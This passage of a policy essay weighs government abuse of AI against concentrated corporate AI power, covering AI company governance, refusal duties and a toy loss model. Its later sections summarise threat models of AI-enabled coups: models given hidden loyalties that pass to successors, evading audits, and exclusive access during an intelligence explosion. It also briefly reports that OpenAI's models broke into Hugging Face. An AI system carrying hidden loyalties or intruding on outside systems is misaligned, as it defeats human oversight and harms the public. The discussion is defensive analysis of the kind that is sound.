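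Licence terms that forbid certain uses of an open model would do little to bind the federal government. Under a statute known as section 1498, a copyright owner whose work the United States uses without permission can claim compensation but cannot get an order to stop. A developer might therefore be paid for a forbidden use of its model without being able to prevent it. A company can also make exceptions to its own terms. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use until November 2024, when the company exempted US national security agencies and their contractors. Large buyers can also set common terms that weaken such restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, for example, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use", including uses a developer might otherwise forbid.

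Professional codes bind individuals wherever they work, so in principle they do not depend on how many companies there are. American medical associations forbid doctors to take part in executions. In February 2006, two anaesthesiologists withdrew hours before an execution in California because a court order might have required them to intervene. The state postponed the execution and has not carried one out since, though lawsuits and later a governor's moratorium also contributed.

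Doctors can enforce a code of ethics partly because a doctor who breaks it can lose their licence. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, and a professional society can do little to a software engineer beyond expelling them. A licensing system would take years to build and would give whoever ran it considerable power over who could enter the industry. If its code barred members from bidding for certain contracts, *Professional Engineers* would also be an obstacle, because putting a restraint of trade in a code of ethics does not make it lawful.

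### Refusal by employees

Employees have more legal freedom to act together than their employers do. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, human labour is not an article of commerce, and employees who jointly refuse work over their own conditions are largely exempt from antitrust law. The Washington lawyers could not use this exemption because they were independent businesspeople. An engineer can also resign. But labour law gives employees weaker protection against dismissal when they protest about a product's purpose than when they protest about pay or conditions.

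Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 shows the strength and the weakness of this route. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the drone programme, some resigned, and Google let the contract expire. It also promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. But the programme continued with other contractors, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

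Staff at frontier AI firms have unusual bargaining power because few people can do their jobs. They also move often between the same companies, so a norm of refusal among them could spread across the industry without any agreement between employers. The norm would be harder to maintain in an industry of fifty companies, because people who welcome military work could gather at a few of them. It would also weaken as AI took over more of the engineering.

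### Competing models on concentrated chips and clouds

Another possibility is to let AI developers compete while a few companies keep control of the hardware that runs their models. Businesses could choose among models, but a cloud company's refusal to run any of them for a forbidden purpose would still be hard to bypass.

The remaining check would depend on the companies that are perhaps least inclined to use it. A chipmaker usually does not know what customers do with its chips. Nvidia, for example, now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This helps enforce export rules, but a chip's location does not show whether it is processing weather forecasts or protesters' phone records.

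Nvidia is also closely tied to the government. It needs official approval to sell advanced chips in China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, cultivated a relationship with President Trump while lobbying for those sales. Huang resigned during a scandal in November, and Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. Nvidia therefore seems unlikely to deny the same administration its chips on principle.

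Cloud companies can withdraw a service from a customer, as Microsoft did with an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, but they usually promise not to look at customers' data. Relying on cloud companies would also leave model developers exposed to any government that could pressure those companies.

### A statute that binds every supplier

A law could make all suppliers refuse. For example, Congress could forbid companies to sell AI for searching Americans' location records unless a court has approved the search. This would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than coordinating with each other. It would also remove the incentive to sell what competitors refuse to sell, and it would work as well with fifty suppliers as with one.

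A law restricting AI surveillance would have to cover more companies than most current AI proposals do. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft safety bill based on a framework that applies only to the largest developers. A company that trains very large models is covered if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those thresholds make sense for dangers that only the most capable models create. A surveillance law with the same thresholds would fail, since a small contractor could carry out the surveillance with an older model.

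Even a law covering every seller would not reach an agency that had already downloaded an open-weight model, so Congress would also have to limit what agencies themselves may do. The duty on suppliers would then matter mainly if officials ignored those limits and still needed a company's help. Suppliers who knowingly helped would risk penalties, unless Congress later gave them immunity, as it did for telephone companies in 2008.

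The politics are more favourable than they were a year ago. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, and Lau and colleagues report that the party's oversight agenda includes federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. But most of the bills described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) deal with data centres, cyberattacks, jobs or the safety of the models themselves. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the two companies' leaders renewed their calls for stricter rules on 30 November, but those calls were also about safeguards on advanced AI systems.

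A president who wanted to keep the surveillance could veto the bill. Overriding the veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

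## Whether firms or governments are easier to hold to account

A president can veto a surveillance law that most of Congress supports, and an AI company can drop a red line without consulting anyone outside the company. Either decision may be a mistake, so it matters how easily the people affected can get it corrected. For that to happen, someone has to be able to demand reasons, reverse the decision or remove whoever made it soon enough to prevent most of the harm.

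### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how people correct organisations. People unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain and press for change (voice). Customers mostly rely on exit and citizens on voice. Exit is quick and needs nobody's agreement, but it doesn't show the organisation what went wrong. Voice does, but it takes effort and works only if somebody has a reason to listen.

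Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The shippers most likely to complain had already switched to lorries, and public money covered the railway's losses. Similarly, if a large bank leaves an AI supplier because it dislikes the supplier's rules, the schools and small businesses that stay lose their most influential ally.

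Switching companies also doesn't help much when every company has the same fault. Suppose three AI companies all keep users' conversations for too long, and each loses 10% of its customers a year over it. If those customers move to the other two companies, each company gains about as many as it loses, so none has a reason to change.

Citizens cannot easily leave their country, which is one reason they need votes and courts. Customers of a dominant AI company cannot easily leave either, but they have no vote in how it is run. The table compares the main ways to correct a decision in the United States.

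| Who acts | Can they demand reasons? | Can they reverse the decision? | Can they remove the decision-maker? | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government: voters | Only by pressing candidates | Indirectly | Yes, if the post is elected | Two to four years |
| Government: courts | Yes, in a lawsuit | Yes, if it is unlawful | No | Weeks for a temporary order, often years for a final one |
| Government: Congress | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, by passing a law | Only by impeachment | Months to years |
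| Government: people requesting records | They get documents rather than reasons | No | No | 20 working days in law, often much longer |
| Company: customers | Only if they are important | Only for themselves, by leaving | No | Days to months |
| Company: shareholders | At meetings and in some lawsuits | Rarely | Only with enough votes | Usually once a year |
| Company: board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Days |
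| Company: regulators | Yes, within their powers | Yes, if it is unlawful | Rarely | Months to years |
| Company: employees and press | Informally | Sometimes, through pressure | Sometimes | Days to months |

### Correcting a government

In the Anthropic dispute, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after the company sued. Voters had to wait until November, when they gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, but neither President Trump nor Defense Secretary Hegseth was on the ballot. Congress can summon officials to explain themselves only if enough members want to, and few may want to in an emergency. Strover recalls that Russ Feingold was the only senator to vote against the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001.

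Secrecy weakens all of these checks. In 2008 Amnesty International and others challenged the law behind much of the NSA's warrantless surveillance of foreigners. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), because the challengers could not show that the government was about to intercept their own communications, which only the government knew. Officials may brief congressional committees on a secret programme, but members who object cannot freely tell the public why. Agencies can withhold classified records under the Freedom of Information Act, and The Intercept had to sue for the Pentagon's documents about OpenAI and eventually got some.

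### Correcting a company

The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to companies, and it lets agencies withhold their suppliers' trade secrets. So both official and commercial secrecy can hide a classified AI contract. Regulators can demand documents from a company, but few laws govern whom an AI company must serve or refuse. The Federal Trade Commission might pursue a company that lied about its red lines, but it could do little about one that openly abandoned them.

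Employees can act much faster. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* opens with this episode and discusses requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on security and safety. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not run the company without the staff, and a committee would not have solved that problem.

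The employees were not acting for the public, either. Many stood to make money from a planned share sale that Altman's dismissal put at risk. In 2026, as Strover notes, OpenAI's lead robotics researcher quit over the Pentagon agreement, but the resignation did not undo it.

Accountability can get worse when a government and a company make a decision together. Marciniak observes that workers find it harder to contest an automated decision when several contractors hold the data, documentation and expertise. People claiming benefits could face the same problem. A benefits office might reject a claim based on a model's output without being able to explain the model, and the supplier might owe the claimant no explanation.

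When a decision is public, a democratic government is easier to hold to account than a dominant company, because people can vote or sue without being shareholders or important customers. A company may respond faster than a government when its customers have good alternatives, but if a company can constrain the government by refusing to serve it, the government is a customer without good alternatives. Some AI developers have tried to make up for weak customer pressure with unusual boards.

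### Who oversees Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). This allows directors to put safety before profit but gives the public no way to punish them if they don't. Anthropic gave the public's lack of recourse as a reason for creating its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

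The Trust gets its power from a special share that lets it elect and remove certain directors. In 2023 it could choose one of five, with more to follow, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It now elects four of seven, according to *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026). Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so the public has no say in who they are. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July 2026, though *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reports that critics still question the structure.

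The Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Its power to elect directors also doesn't give it a direct vote on a contract or a red line.

Anthropic's seven founders hold a different special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. A majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Four people can therefore outvote all the public shareholders combined. According to the blogger thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. If that is right, the Trust can check management only while the founders and staff accept it.

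There is no public record of the Trust removing a director or overruling management. It may have agreed with every major decision or won changes in private, but outsiders cannot tell. Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic qualifies for Nasdaq's exemption for "controlled companies", which do not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). She is also a founder and the chief executive's sister.

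### Who oversees OpenAI

OpenAI's overseers have more formal power. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release. In safety and security decisions, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that criticised the restructuring, regrets that this rule does not explicitly cover other decisions, such as lobbying.

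The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained these terms as a condition of allowing the restructuring. Both are elected, so voters in two states have an indirect say in how OpenAI is run, which is more than voters have at Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said her office needed power to "hold OpenAI accountable". But companies can also leave. During California's review, a leak suggested that OpenAI's executives were seriously considering moving the company out of the state, according to SFist (2025). A regulator that fears losing a large employer has a reason to accept weaker terms.

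The committee has twice formally requested a delay to a model, and management did not resist, according to testimony by its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging but noted that nobody has published when or why the delays happened. The delays are still better evidence of working oversight than anything known about Anthropic's Trust.

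The committee's independence is more doubtful. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the Foundation's board and the business's board are identical except for Kolter, who sits only on the Foundation's. Directors who serve on both boards are largely supervising themselves. OpenAI had to have at least two Foundation directors outside the business's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Ten months later it still had only Kolter, and the two directors it had added to both boards ran companies that were large OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff.

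A serious failure tested this arrangement in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. The public also cannot tell whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, or whether any overseer considered the agreement's limits on surveillance.

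### How voluntary commitments have changed

Overseers are most useful when a company wants to abandon a promise. Gantt says that seven AI companies pledged at the White House in 2023 to do safety testing, and that most had quietly backed away from the pledge by 2025. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its published policy.

Anthropic's main change, the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum. The policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. The new version relies more on published risk reports and safety plans. Under the 2024 version, the board could change the policy after consulting the Trust,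 which had no veto.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, included this revision in a list of company decisions he found disappointing. He also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules for models it uses only internally. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replies by pointing to decisions that cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing the Pentagon. Both lists can be accurate. Anthropic itself chose to give up a promise that would have made it lose ground to rivals and to keep one that lost it a government customer.

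In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain objects that it leaves out several promises from OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, including one to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical capabilities. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but some of OpenAI's strictest promises remain voluntary.

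A government can revise its own policies as easily as a firm can. The Pentagon, for example, could revise its directive on autonomous weapons. Statutes are harder to change because both chambers of Congress have to agree, usually in public.

### What a stock-market listing alters

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Gantt had argued that once the company answered to public shareholders, its directors' duties would discourage it from keeping a costly red line. That legal pressure is weaker than Gantt suggested, because a public benefit corporation may put its purpose ahead of profit. Public shareholders also cannot outvote the founders or elect the Trust's directors.

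The financial pressure is more serious. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could easily survive losing another Pentagon contract. But if the government frightened away Anthropic's business customers, as the Pentagon tried to do, the company might be unable to pay for the computers it has promised to rent.

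In Delaware, listing a company makes it much easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. Only shareholders can bring this kind of lawsuit, and at an unlisted company they need at least 2% of the shares between them. At the offer price, which valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, that would be $22 billion of stock. At a listed company they need only $2 million of stock. A charity could buy that much and sue if Anthropic ignored its purpose, although courts generally give directors a lot of discretion in striking the balance.

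A listed company must also publish regular accounts and describe its risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. These rules protect people who might lose money on the shares, and would not necessarily reveal that the company had relaxed a surveillance limit in a small classified contract.

On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's AI systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi interprets the company's filing to mean that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own. The two statements may be compatible, because the company could delay a particular dangerous model and still race its rivals in general. But the public has no way to enforce Amodei's promise.

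### People outside the United States

Most people affected by American AI can't vote in American elections or choose the companies' boards, but they may still have more ways to correct an American company than to correct the American government. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. US law, by contrast, lets the NSA target foreigners abroad without an individual court order, and the Constitution gives them little protection.

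But an American company also has to obey its own government. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. US sanctions generally forbid American companies from serving the people sanctioned. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

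Microsoft gave a narrower account, in which its president, Brad Smith, said it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. The company acknowledged the "disconnection" of a sanctioned official and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision. When the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges that June, Microsoft said it had not suspended their accounts and had changed its policies to protect customers in such situations. This suggests it may have had some choice about Khan's account too.

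Two American human rights advocates who worked with the International Criminal Court sued the US government, and in July 2025 a federal judge barred it from enforcing the sanctions order against them, on free speech grounds. The court's foreign staff could not count on the same constitutional protection. To reduce its dependence on Microsoft, the court decided that autumn to replace the company's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. The case counts against the hope that powerful companies will restrain governments, because the court's dependence on Microsoft gave Washington a way to put pressure on people abroad.

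### Making refusals more legitimate

A dominant company could accept some of the duties that public bodies owe when they turn people down. Customers would then depend less on the company's goodwill, and if a legislature wrote these duties into law, courts or regulators could enforce them.

| Duty | What it would require | How far developers meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | State in advance which uses the company refuses, and any exceptions | Leading developers publish usage policies, but terms for governments can differ and often stay private |
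| Reasons | Explain each important refusal to the customer | Anthropic explained its two red lines publicly, but no general duty requires this |
| Notice | Give the customer time to find a substitute | Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch, but has cut off another customer within days |
| Appeal | Let someone independent review the refusal | Anthropic and OpenAI let suspended users appeal, but only to the company itself |
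| Equal treatment | Apply the same rule to similar customers | Anthropic's red lines covered every customer, but commercial rivalry has influenced whom it serves |

The customer in the third and fifth rows was Windsurf, a start-up that makes coding software. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. That is a normal commercial reason, but the case shows why a dominant supplier should have to say whether it is refusing a customer on principle or to hurt a competitor.

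A European regulation of 2019 set a precedent for such duties. It required online marketplaces to give business users reasons and usually 30 days' notice before ending their service, and required larger marketplaces to handle complaints. An AI supplier would need an exception for emergencies, so that it could immediately cut off someone building a biological weapon. The body that hears appeals would also have to be independent of the agencies that buy AI, or a government could use that body to overturn any refusal the government disliked.

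No leading developer publicly meets all five duties. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic came close to meeting four of them but fell short on appeal, because only its own management could reconsider the red lines. Yet when officials made it disable its newest models in June 2026, Anthropic said that such limits belonged in a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to Gantt. A customer that could not replace Claude would have good reason to ask Anthropic for a process that meets the same standards.

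## How to weigh the two dangers against each other

Appeals, audits and elections can correct a bad decision only while the people who made it still have to accept the result. The worst outcome of either danger is that someone becomes powerful enough to ignore these checks. A government could use AI to make itself permanent, or a company could use it to become stronger than the government. How much market concentration is worth tolerating depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is, and on what a supplier could do about it by refusing to provide its AI.

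### Who could stage an AI-enabled coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine both dangers together. They ask how a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a country using AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try this. Such AI would be far more capable than the systems of early 2025, so the report describes future risks.

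In a military coup, soldiers seize key buildings and announce a new government. A leader already in office can instead carry out an executive coup by removing the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. In the AXRP podcast episode *46 – Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that during a military coup, each unit wants to be on the side it thinks the others will join. A few soldiers can therefore be enough. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers there expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, a protection that disappears if machines replace the soldiers.

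### Three risk factors, for a state and for a firm

AI systems could openly obey one leader, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. A head of state is best placed to arrange this because he often commands the armed forces. During a crisis with a rival power, a president could insist that military robots follow his orders, and there might be no rule for what they should do if an order is illegal. Davidson thinks this could be enough for a coup, even without secrecy or unusually clever AI advice. A chief executive can demand the same obedience from the AI systems that replace the company's engineers, but has no comparable claim on an army.

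AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve their owner while working for someone else. A developer has the advantage here because it trains the models. If AI systems did most of the company's research, an executive could tell them to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until the army bought a model that had it. Hiding this would be difficult. Davidson points out that someone might expose the plot five years later by testing a stored copy of the model with a better method. An army would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and the plotter would need to control enough of them without contractors or security staff noticing. A president can usually avoid these risks by openly asking for loyalty.

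The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people keep the most capable systems to themselves. Developers have some exclusive access by default, since they use new models internally for months before releasing them. A government would have to take over development or restrict access on security grounds to get such access. A lead of a few months would matter most in an intelligence explosion, when AI systems that do AI research quickly build much better successors. Whoever had the lead could get better strategic advice than any opponent, break into military systems or design new weapons in secret.

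Each risk factor makes the others worse. An executive can use openly loyal AI researchers to build secretly loyal models, and outside auditors with weaker tools are less likely to catch him.

This analysis suggests that a head of state has the easier route to open control and a dominant firm the easier route to hidden control, but it doesn't establish which is more likely. Davidson guessed that the United States had about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup of any kind, and called the number "very made up". There is much more historical evidence about states than about companies. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, while the closest corporate precedent Davidson could offer was an American fruit company that arranged a coup in a much poorer country. As far as he knows, arms manufacturers have not tried to take over the countries they supply, but they have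 competitors and need a national army's soldiers to use their weapons. A company that was the sole supplier of an automated army would face neither obstacle, so the historical record is less reassuring about such a company.

### Several suppliers and shared authority

Forethought wants to prevent anyone, in a company or a government, from controlling enough AI to act alone. It recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers and that no single person be able to direct enough military systems for a coup. Buying robots from five manufacturers would not provide that independence if all five had used the same developer's model to design them.

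A single AI project would be more dangerous than several. Nobody outside it would understand the technology well enough to look for secret loyalties, and nobody could rely on the project's own AI systems to find them. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best models. The army and the civil service would both depend on it, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect both. Davidson thinks two developers would provide much of the protection, because each could audit the other's models. One company's model might control a robot, for instance, while the other's could shut it down.

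An extra supplier usually makes it easier for the government to get around a refusal, unless the law requires two suppliers' systems to work together, in which case the government needs both to comply. Suppose each supplier independently has a 50% chance of refusing an abusive order. The government then gets its way 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²) if it needs only one supplier, and 25% of the time (0.5²) if it needs both. But requiring both also means that either company could stop a legitimate operation. The legislature would have to impose the requirement beforehand, because a government planning an abuse would not choose it.

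Forethought also wants contracts to let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects. This supports something like Anthropic's red lines, but it gives the government a matching power over the company. For example, under this proposal private companies could not develop powerful AI-designed weapons without government oversight.

A check on one side can strengthen the other. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might prevent a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so. Davidson worries that a few companies would have little bargaining power if the executive demanded models without safeguards. He thinks even a single national project could be safer than the present arrangement if its designers took the risk of coups seriously, but he would prefer several regulated companies. Forethought accepts that a single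 project could reduce racing between developers and protect models from theft, but would centralise only if other risks made it necessary.

### Losing power without a coup

Power could also become concentrated without anyone seizing it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that she gives more weight than Davidson does to wealth and to people's ability to understand what is going on. She fears a future in which the United States still holds elections, but political parties use biased AI systems to pick candidates, people without jobs vote for whoever offers the best payments, and a handful of rich people decide foreign policy and investment.

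The main cause would be ordinary people's loss of bargaining power. At present workers can strike, and governments need the taxes they pay. If AI did nearly all the work, people would have no labour to withhold, and the government would get its money from AI companies. Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens. Norway is a healthy democracy despite its oil, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. But she notes that oil provides only about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. A country that depended on AI for almost everything would be in a more extreme position than any of these.

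The comparison is only suggestive. Retired and unemployed people in today's democracies keep their votes although they do no paid work, and Hadshar accepts that the values behind this count for something. She also thinks manual workers might gain bargaining power for a while before robots replaced them, giving them time to demand better institutions. The world is also still far from domination by one company. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, equal to about 0.6% of world output.

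A supplier's refusal does little about this danger, because there may be no abusive demand to refuse. Adding suppliers may not help much either, if the same few people own them or the suppliers all want the same policies. In the less extreme version of Hadshar's scenario, a fairly broad set of organisations ends up in charge, and elections still matter very little.

### A worked example

A small model helps to show how the number of firms affects the two dangers. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate, since nobody has measured any of them. Suppose N equal firms supply AI and the government makes an abusive demand. Each firm refuses independently with probability r, and the government needs only one to agree. The chance that they all refuse is rᴺ, so:

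Expected loss = A(1 − rᴺ) + K/N

A is the expected harm from state abuse without any check, and K is the harm from private power under a monopoly. Dividing K by N assumes that private power falls in proportion to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is 10,000/N for N equal firms. With A = 10, r = 0.5 and K = 4, the results are:

| Number of firms | Harm from the state | Harm from private power | Expected loss |
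|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| Very many | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Monopoly has the lowest loss in this case. It beats full dispersal whenever A(1 − r) + K < A, which simplifies to K < A × r. A monopoly is therefore worth having only if its private power does less harm (K) than its refusal prevents on average (A × r, which is 5 here).

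A market of a few firms can be worse than either a monopoly or a market of many firms. Each additional firm halves the chance that they all refuse the government, so with five firms the chance is only about 3%. The public then loses nearly all of the check on government, while the five firms' private power still does a fifth as much harm as a monopolist's would.

That result depends heavily on r, how often each firm refuses. If each firm refused 90% of the time, the loss would be 5 with one firm, 3.9 with two and about 4 with three, so a small group would be better than a monopoly. The history of telephone and technology companies gives little reason to expect firms to be that reliable.

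The example also assumes that a monopolist is as likely to refuse as any other firm, but it may be easier to pressure, as anti-monopolists argue. If the monopolist's r falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected loss under monopoly rises to 11 (10 × 0.7 + 4). Monopoly is then worse than full dispersal, at 10, or two firms that each still refuse half the time, at 9.5. Nobody knows the true value of r, and this modest change in it is enough to reverse the ranking.

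### What the example leaves out

Real companies do not decide independently, and may all refuse or all give in. If they always made the same decision, with a 50% chance of refusing, they would stop the government half the time however many there were. The loss with N firms would be 5 + 4/N, or 9 for one firm and 5.8 for five, and concentration would have no advantage. The case for concentration therefore depends on rivals being willing to take work that another company has refused, as OpenAI was in February 2026.

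The formula also adds harm from the state to harm from the firm as if the two were separate. But a monopolist might agree to an abusive demand in return for protection from competitors. Its r would then be zero and the loss would be 14, higher than anything in the table. Even 14 could be too low, because a president who can demand loyal military robots and a company with exclusive access to the best models could do things together that neither could do alone.

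Dividing K by N is also a guess. If two developers can check each other for secret loyalties, adding the second might remove much more than half of the danger from private power. Dividing K by N² would give two firms a loss of 8.5, which is lower than the monopolist's 9. But K might hardly fall as N rises if power gradually passed to a wealthy industry rather than to one company.

A and K also depend on how long each harm would last. Suppose a state abuse does 2.5 units of harm a year. If voters end it after four years, A is 10, but if the government stays in power for forty years, A is 100, and a firm that could stop it half the time would justify accepting a great deal of private power. Likewise, private power that does 1 unit of harm a year adds up to 4 over four years and 40 over forty. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could make either kind of rule last much longer, because strikes and uprisings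 would not work against an automated economy and army, and AI systems could preserve a ruler's aims after his death. Secret surveillance by a government that still faces elections is much less serious than such lasting rule, and so is a monopoly that a court can still break up. Most of the weight should therefore go to whichever danger is more likely to become permanent, and the coup report gives reasons to think that either could.

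The most important omission is that laws can lower A directly. Suppose bans, court orders and independent audits halved it to 5. The loss with very many firms would fall from 10 to 5, whereas varying the number of firms in the original example changes the loss by at most about 1.5. The loss under a monopoly would be 6.5, so monopoly would no longer be the better choice, because the company would have less government abuse to prevent but just as much power of its own. Relying on a dominant firm therefore makes most sense where laws restraining government are weak.

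Laws can also lower K. Audits for secret loyalties and a duty to disclose what a company's best internal models can do would make a monopolist less dangerous without creating a rival.
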